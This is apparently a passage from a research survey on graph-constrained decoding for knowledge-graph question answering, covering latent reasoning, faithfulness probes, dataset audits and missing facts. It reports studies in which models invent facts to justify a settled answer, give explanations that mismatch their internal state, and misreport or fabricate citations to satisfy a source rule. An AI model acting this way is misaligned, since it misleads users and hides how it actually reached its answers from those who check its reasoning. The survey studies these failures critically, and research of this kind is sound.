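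In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by training four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance. But they could answer immediately when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training, or when two invented facts had appeared in the same training document or prompt.

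Both constrained systems create conditions like these. GCR's training examples put the triples of a two-hop path in a single line of text, and DoG's prompt lists the facts together, so their models may be able to combine the facts without writing them down for at least some questions. They can't always do this, since DoG's models did much better on 2WikiMultihop when they wrote a chain.

Newer models are better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. In these January 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.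 Gemini's hidden reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked responses that returned any reasoning as incorrect. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Gemini's scores depended partly on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% and 18%. The filler contained no information about the question, but it gave the model more tokens to compute over. A written path could help in the same way, whatever facts it contains. This is less likely for the small models in GCR and DoG, because only the most capable models gained much from filler.

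#### The order of the internal steps

A model that answers without writing out its steps may not work through them in the order of a knowledge-graph path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops that the models had answered correctly. To see which entities the hidden states contained, they copied the states into a separate prompt and had the model continue it. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the question's last token. The first intermediate entity became readable at layer 5.6, at the name of the question's subject. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, the longest that GCR's main trie is built for.

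Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once and then extract an answer, instead of completing one hop before starting the next. Readings from early layers are noisy, so the exact order is uncertain. If the conclusion is right, a path could list true facts that the model recalled but misrepresent how the model combined them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate entity but don't use it in their higher layers.

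A model that can make both hops internally can answer without writing out a path. It writes one because its training or prompt requires it. Most WebQSP questions take one hop, so for these the model only has to recall a single fact. But a model that can answer without the path may still take its answer from it, particularly after training on paths that always end at the correct answer.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

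Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They gave five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe on the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUC was lower, at 0.69 to 0.88, on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

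To test whether the hidden states influence the answer, researchers pushed them towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The push continued while the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect may have been on the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

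A graph mask would block the invented fact about Messi. A model that had settled on the wrong answer would then have to justify it with real facts from the graph that don't support it, or write a path from the graph that leads to a different answer and then ignore that path.

However, a model can start with an answer and still follow a path that contradicts it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

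### Decodable structure and unfaithful text

Researchers can also use probes to look for the structure of an argument. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) represented logic, mathematics and coding problems as networks in which premises lead to intermediate conclusions and then to an answer. These networks show which statements depend on which, and are not knowledge graphs. Probes trained on the hidden states of Qwen3 models predicted how deep each statement was in the argument, how many steps separated two statements, and whether one led directly to the other. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and much less well when the researchers removed the surrounding problem or shuffled the labels.

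As Qwen3-14B wrote its reasoning on logic problems, the correct network became easier to recover in runs that ended correctly, but not in runs that ended incorrectly. The researchers also adjusted the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the correct network. Among 363 continuations of reasoning that had originally gone wrong, this raised the number of correct answers from 47 to between 63 and 73. It had almost no effect on reasoning that had originally been right. The structure therefore seems to influence the answer. However, the comparison was with no adjustment, and a random adjustment of the same size would have been a stricter control. The adjustment also used the correct proof, so it gave the model information it wouldn't normally have.

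Internal structure of this kind doesn't ensure that the written explanation matches it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (June 2026), Ananthula and Kumarappan trained small models to explain computer code and make claims about it, such as how its running time grows. During training, a classifier had to predict the correct claims from the hidden states of the explanation. It scored 98.6% on their measure of how well the states encoded the claims.

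The explanations were still usually wrong, giving the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, when choosing at random among the three options would have given 33%. For example, a model correctly labelled a sorting program's running time as growing with the square of the input size, but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass."

The training data deliberately paired code with mismatched explanations, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary models make such errors. Ananthula and Kumarappan also say that they did not test causal faithfulness in the full sense. But the result shows why a probe on a graph path would not be enough to establish faithfulness. Researchers might decode "Mobile" from the hidden states of a path that runs through Russell's team even though that path is a poor explanation of the answer.

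### A test for constrained decoders

For a system like GCR, researchers could start with a probe at the marker that opens the path. The probe could rank the entities at the ends of the allowed paths, since a yes-or-no probe won't work when the answer can be any of thousands of entities. In the earlier example with five triples, these are Mobile, Alabama, the Raiders and Oakland. The question is where Russell is from, which already favours places, so the probe has to beat a guess based on the question type. It should also separate the answer from the relation, because the model might already encode "born in" but not yet the city.

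The next step is to patch the path's final entity. Take a second run about another player, whose path uses the same relation and ends at Tampa. Copy the hidden states of "Tampa" from that run into the position of "Mobile" in Russell's run, and leave everything before that position unchanged. The effect, as a share of the whole difference between the two runs, is

(*P*_patched − *P*_Russell) / (*P*_other − *P*_Russell),

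where each *P* is the probability of answering "Tampa". If this is 0.01 in Russell's run, 0.81 in the other player's run and 0.61 after the patch, the share is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The researchers could then keep Russell's path and patch only the token just before it. If that raised the probability to just 0.09, the share would be 10%, and the answer would depend mainly on the end of the path. The opposite pattern would suggest that the model had settled on its answer earlier.

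Both names must have the same number of tokens, and the patch has to be early enough in the network to affect the processing of later tokens. In one of Ananthula and Kumarappan's tests, patching the first of two layers changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases, while patching the last layer had no effect. The table shows how researchers might interpret the two measurements together.

| Answer readable before the path | Answer follows the patched entity | Likely explanation |
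|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model got the answer from the path |
| Yes | Yes | The model may have chosen the path to fit its answer, then copied the last entity |
| Yes | No | The answer came from memory |
| No | No | The answer came from elsewhere in the text, or the probe missed it |

In the second row, the early answer may have influenced the choice of path or merely matched it. Researchers could test this by pushing the model's state towards "Oakland" before the path begins, then letting the model write a new path under the mask. If it switched from Russell's birthplace to his team and continued to Oakland, it would be choosing relations to reach an answer. A failure to switch would be less informative, because the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering a model, as *ChainSearch* (2026) cautions.

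No one appears to have published either measurement for a graph-constrained decoder. Cox and colleagues come closest to the probe, but their models wrote free text and chose between two answers. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) comes closer to the patch. Its models learned the structure of a graph from a long prompt, and patching the last token's state changed which neighbouring node they favoured next. However, those models were unconstrained and were not answering factual questions.

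These tests need access to hidden states. Researchers have this access for the open models that write GCR's paths, but not for ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, which give the final answers in GCR's main experiments. They can test whether those two models use the paths only by changing the text.

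## Audits of the graphs and the test questions

A path mask checks each step against the graph, so it lets the graph's errors into the path. If Freebase listed Tampa as JaMarcus Russell's birthplace, the mask would block "Mobile" and the model would write "Tampa". The path would still be faithful in Luo and colleagues' sense. Longer paths are more likely to contain an error. If 95% of a graph's triples were true and the false ones were randomly distributed, about 90% of two-hop paths and 86% of three-hop paths would be entirely true.

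Freebase is out of date, and other graphs can contain errors made by the programs that extracted their facts from text. A constrained model also can't write a true step that is missing from the graph.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, manually checked whether the listed answer was correct and the question was clear in over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets. On average, they judged 57% of the pairs correct. The table gives their results for five of the datasets.

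| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 10 points for WebQSP and 6 for CWQ. The figures for the smaller samples contain small errors, because the paper also gives 25% for MetaQA, and no whole number out of 60 comes to 98.7%. The audit covered questions and answers, not triples, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of Freebase itself.

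Some WebQSP questions have wrong or outdated answers, and others are ambiguous or have no factual answer. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" the listed answer is 2005, though the question asks for a place. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*. "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer. For "Who is the president of Peru now?" the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

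The Peru question favours systems that follow the graph. WebQSP's answers come from queries over Freebase, so an outdated fact can appear in both the graph and the answer key. A constrained model that follows Freebase to Humala is marked correct, while a model that names the current president is marked wrong. Accuracy on WebQSP therefore can't reveal errors that the graph and the answer key share.

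The audit also affects how to interpret high scores. GCR's best Hit on WebQSP was 92.7. If only 52% of the test pairs are sound, GCR must have matched the answer key on at least 40.7% of all questions despite a fault in the question or answer, which is about 85% of the faulty pairs. Some of these matches are legitimate, since an incomplete list of answers can still include a right one. But much of the score must measure agreement with Freebase and its annotators rather than with the facts.

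Comparisons between two versions of one system are safer, because both are scored against the same answer key. But a mask steers answers towards Freebase's facts and spellings, so an answer key that shares Freebase's faults may still slightly favour the masked version. DoG's gains from its mask were small enough for this bias to matter.

Scoring rules can also misjudge answers. Under exact matching, "Australian dollar" is marked wrong for "What is the Australian dollar called?" because the answer key has "AUD". Other rules are too lenient. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that in some studies the stated metric counts only the top-ranked answer, but the code accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output.

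#### A cleaner test set

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions about Wikidata. A language model wrote each question together with a database query, and the program kept only questions whose query returned the listed answers. In a hand check, 289 of 300 pairs were correct.

On this set, GCR with GPT-4o had a top-answer score of 52.5%, or 62.8% when another model judged the answers and could accept different wording. GPT-4o without a graph scored about five points lower on both measures, at 47.9% and 57.5%. When its prompt contained exactly the facts that support each answer, GPT-4o scored 89.6% and 92.2%, so finding the right facts seems to be the main difficulty.

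GCR scores much lower here than on WebQSP, but the new questions are also harder, because they need at least two hops and use a different graph. The drop therefore can't be used to measure how much faulty answer keys had inflated GCR's results on WebQSP.

### Deleting facts from the graph

GCR's experiments use about 7% of Freebase's triples, based on the total of 126 million given in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). WebQSP and CWQ are poor tests of the effect of gaps in the graph, because they include only questions that Freebase could answer.

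To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues deleted triples and reran three systems: RoG, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever, which gives a model a small retrieved subgraph. In one test they deleted 20% of all triples at random. In another they deleted one triple from one of the shortest paths from question to answer. The table gives the average percentage of the listed answers that appeared in the output.

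| System | Test set | Full graph | 20% deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| RoG | CWQ | 57.5 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | WebQSP | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| Think-on-Graph | CWQ | 48.9 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |
| G-Retriever | CWQ | 35.4 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 14.9 |

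Breaking one path lowered RoG's score on WebQSP by 11 points, over two fifths of what the graph had contributed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RoG depends on a few learned patterns and doesn't look for other routes. In some cases, as they acknowledge, no other route may have existed, and then even a perfect reasoner would have failed.

All three systems still did better with a damaged graph than with none. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) reports the opposite for Think-on-Graph, which did worse with incomplete graphs than its language model did alone. The results may differ because of what the researchers removed. According to *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which reuses the *Generate-on-Graph* test sets, the deletions targeted triples critical to the questions.

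In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the location of missing facts matters. They gave 13 systems the supporting facts for 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, then removed up to 30% of those facts in four different ways. For every system, removing facts next to the answer lowered F1 the most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Random removal lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing facts around the question's entity, but not next to the answer, lowered it by at most 4.2 points and raised one older system's score by 24.1 points, probably because it removed distractions.

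For four language models that read the facts directly, the loss near the answer was larger when a question had several answers (30.2 points on average) than when it had one (14.4). It was also larger when few supporting facts were available to begin with.

None of these 13 systems masks tokens. Masking would probably make a missing triple next to the answer more damaging to the path, because a trie can't contain a route that ends with that triple. The effect on the final answer is harder to predict, since GCR's models can still answer from memory.

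Artificial deletions also don't fully match real gaps. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* argues that random removal doesn't reproduce the irregular way real graphs are incomplete.

#### Other routes that only suggest the answer

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called BRINK to ensure that facts deleted from a graph could still be inferred from those that remained. A program searched three graphs for rules of the form "if these facts hold, this one probably does too". The researchers then deleted the conclusion, kept the premises, and had GPT-4 write a question about the missing fact. Most systems struggled to recover the answers, though trained systems such as RoG did better. Scores rose substantially when entities had readable names, which suggests that the models were relying on memory.

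Many of the remaining facts only weakly support the answer, though Zhou and colleagues describe them as sufficient to infer it. The program accepted a rule if its conclusion was in the graph for at least 30% of the cases that met its premises. In one example, person 139 is the father of person 14, person 205 is an uncle of person 14, and the expected conclusion is that 205 is 139's brother. He could equally be the mother's brother, but a system that declined to draw the expected conclusion would lose marks.

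### When the right path is missing

One question in the deletion study was which country Justin Bieber was born in. The reference path is a single hop, from Bieber through "nationality" to Canada. This is weak support, because people can be nationals of a country they weren't born in. After Zhou and colleagues deleted that triple, a better path remained, from Bieber's birthplace (London, Ontario) to Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario".

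The table uses facts from the two papers by Zhou and colleagues to show what a trie could contain in this case. Each row lists the most suitable path left after the deletions.

| Deleted | Hop limit | Most suitable path left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | nationality, Canada | Right answer, weak support |
| Nationality | 2 | place of birth, London, contained by, Canada | Right answer, good support |
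| Nationality | 1 | place of birth, London | A city instead of a country |
| Nationality and birthplace | 2 | place lived, Stratford, contained by, Canada | Right answer, weak support |
| Nationality, birthplace and Stratford's location | 2 | place lived, Stratford | Irrelevant |

Every path in the table passes the membership check. In the last case, the trie might also contain a path from Bieber to his father Jeremy and on to his half-brother Jaxon, which is just as valid but even less relevant. The third row shows that a short hop limit has the same effect as a missing fact.

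As before, the finished path doesn't show how low a probability the model gave it. In the last case, for example, the model might give 0.97 of its probability to relations that are no longer available, 0.02 to "place lived" and 0.01 to "has parent".

A program could record the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, here 0.03, and treat a low value as a warning, depending on where it occurs. In the earlier example with five triples, "Mob" had a probability of only 0.15, but the path to Mobile was right and the model was wrong. A low value at an entity may mean that the graph is correcting the model, whereas one at a relation may mean that the graph lacks the kind of fact the question needs. An unfamiliar relation name could also produce a low value, so the warning would need testing.

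### Letting the model abstain

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "no supporting path" to the trie. Every finished output would then be either a path in the graph or a statement that the model found none. The model would need training to use this option well. GCR's training examples all contain a path to a correct answer, so its model was never trained on cases where it should decline. Researchers could create such cases by deleting facts from the graph, then measure how many wrong answers the option prevents and how many right answers it loses.

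Recognising a gap is difficult, and the model in *GRACE* missed nearly half of the cut paths. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) found that graph retrievers tend to keep following links even when the evidence for a chain is inadequate. The paper's system checks whether the evidence is sufficient and turns to text when it isn't. This made the system much less sensitive to missing facts.

Other systems try to fill in facts missing from the graph. *Generate-on-Graph* lets the language model supply them from memory, while *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) searches the web, and does so more often when the graph is less complete. These systems can answer questions on which they would otherwise have to abstain, but they no longer guarantee that every step is in the graph. An added fact may also be correct even if no passage confirms it, so *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* scores correctness and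 textual support separately.

### Obeying a source rule by changing the facts

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, January 2026) tested what models do when they have a strict rule about sources and no way to decline. It asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without search tools, for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, and required them to fill in every field. The journal-only rule was hard to follow because many of the best-known computer science papers appeared at conferences. Twenty students looked up the results, 250 from each model with reasoning on and 250 from each with reasoning off or at its minimum.

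| Result | GPT-5.2, little or no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, little or no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models broke the rule much less often but misreported the source of real papers about twice as often. For example, one listed a NeurIPS conference paper as an IEEE journal article, with a volume and page numbers. Such errors are hard to catch because the title and authors are real.

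GPT-5.2's violations fell by 62 points and its distortions rose by 6, so what Niimi describes as a trade of honest violations for distortions is only a small part of that model's change. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate records rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

Niimi's rule resembles a graph constraint in that the model may have learned a fact that the rule excludes and must still produce something that complies. But that rule was an instruction, which the models could break or satisfy with false details. A mask blocks any output that breaks the rule, so the model can't alter a triple to make it fit. Any similar distortion under a mask would have to take another form, such as justifying an answer with a real but irrelevant path. The experiment used no graph or masking,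 so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Niimi recommends allowing "I don't know" or another fallback answer. The experiment didn't include that option, so how much it would help remains untested.

### Path sets with a coverage guarantee

Instead of choosing between one path and none, a system can return a set of paths with a stated chance that at least one ends at a correct answer. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, published such a method in May 2026. It works as follows:

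1. Train a network to score paths, with lower scores for paths more likely to lead to an answer.
2. Set aside some questions with known answers for calibration. For each one, search the graph and record the lowest score of any path that ends at a correct answer. If the search finds no such path, record infinity.
3. Choose an acceptable risk of failure, *α*. With *n* calibration questions, sort the recorded scores and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold.
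4. For a new question, return every path that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions and *α* is 0.2. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score. If the new question resembles the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It falls at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first eight places, so the chance of success is 80%.

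This argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question could swap places without changing the probabilities. The assumption may fail if users ask about newer events or different subjects. An earlier method, UaG, set a threshold at every hop. Lin and colleagues point out that this breaks exchangeability, because the entities kept at one hop determine which paths are possible at the next. Their method avoids the problem by giving each question a single score.

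The table compares the target with the share of test questions for which the set included a correct answer, and gives the average number of answers per set.

| Target | WebQSP coverage | WebQSP answers | CWQ coverage | CWQ answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.8% | 17.8 | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| 60% | 67.3% | 10.1 | 68.1% | 15.3 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 7.1 | 58.8% | 11.4 |
| 20% | 50.8% | 1.6 | 29.9% | 3.4 |

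Coverage met every target, and the answer sets were much smaller than UaG's, which averaged 98.8 answers on WebQSP at the 70% target. Even so, a user who wants a 70% chance of seeing a right answer has to consider about 18 candidates.

Coverage also exceeded the targets by more than the theory predicts. WebQSP had 283 calibration questions, so at the 20% target the threshold was the 57th-lowest score. The expected coverage was therefore 57/284, or 20%, but the actual coverage was 50.8%. Tied scores could explain some of the excess, but the calibration and test questions may also have differed. Any such difference was harmless here because it raised coverage, but in another setting it could lower coverage.

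Missing facts limit the guarantee too. If the search can't reach a correct answer for more than a fraction *α* of the calibration questions, the threshold becomes infinite. The system then returns every path it found, but for questions whose answers it can't reach, none of those paths is correct. The published proof doesn't account for this case, because it relies on an infinite score always exceeding the threshold.

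The method counts a path as correct if it ends at a listed answer, whatever its relations mean, so coverage doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. The path from Niall Ferguson through his child to his wife would count as correct. So would a path to Ollanta Humala for the question about Peru's current president, since the listed answers come from WebQSP. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the graph, and advise against letting the method replace expert judgement where safety is at stake.

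### Complete records without clinical validation

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a system that produces explanations and recommendations by applying fixed rules to the output of a medical knowledge graph, without a language model. The researchers ran it on the records of 11,289 patients, assessing each for dengue, malaria and influenza. All 1,715,928 rows of evidence pointed to a source in the system's files. A separate checker caught all 450 faults the researchers planted in a sample of explanations.

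Das and colleagues say that these results establish "structural auditability" and that clinical correctness needs separate evaluation. Their checks confirm that the records are consistent and the sources exist, but don't test whether the encoded medical knowledge is right or whether the advice helps patients. Clinicians reviewed only the policy for making recommendations.

One of their experiments shows that traceable advice can change for the wrong reason. When they altered the system to treat partly recorded evidence as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 explanations. In ten dengue cases, the system no longer counted a warning sign, an increased concentration of red cells in the blood, because the graph represented it only partially. It then recommended rest and fluids by mouth instead of urgent review. The researchers could account for every change by replaying the rules,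 so the altered advice was as traceable as the original.
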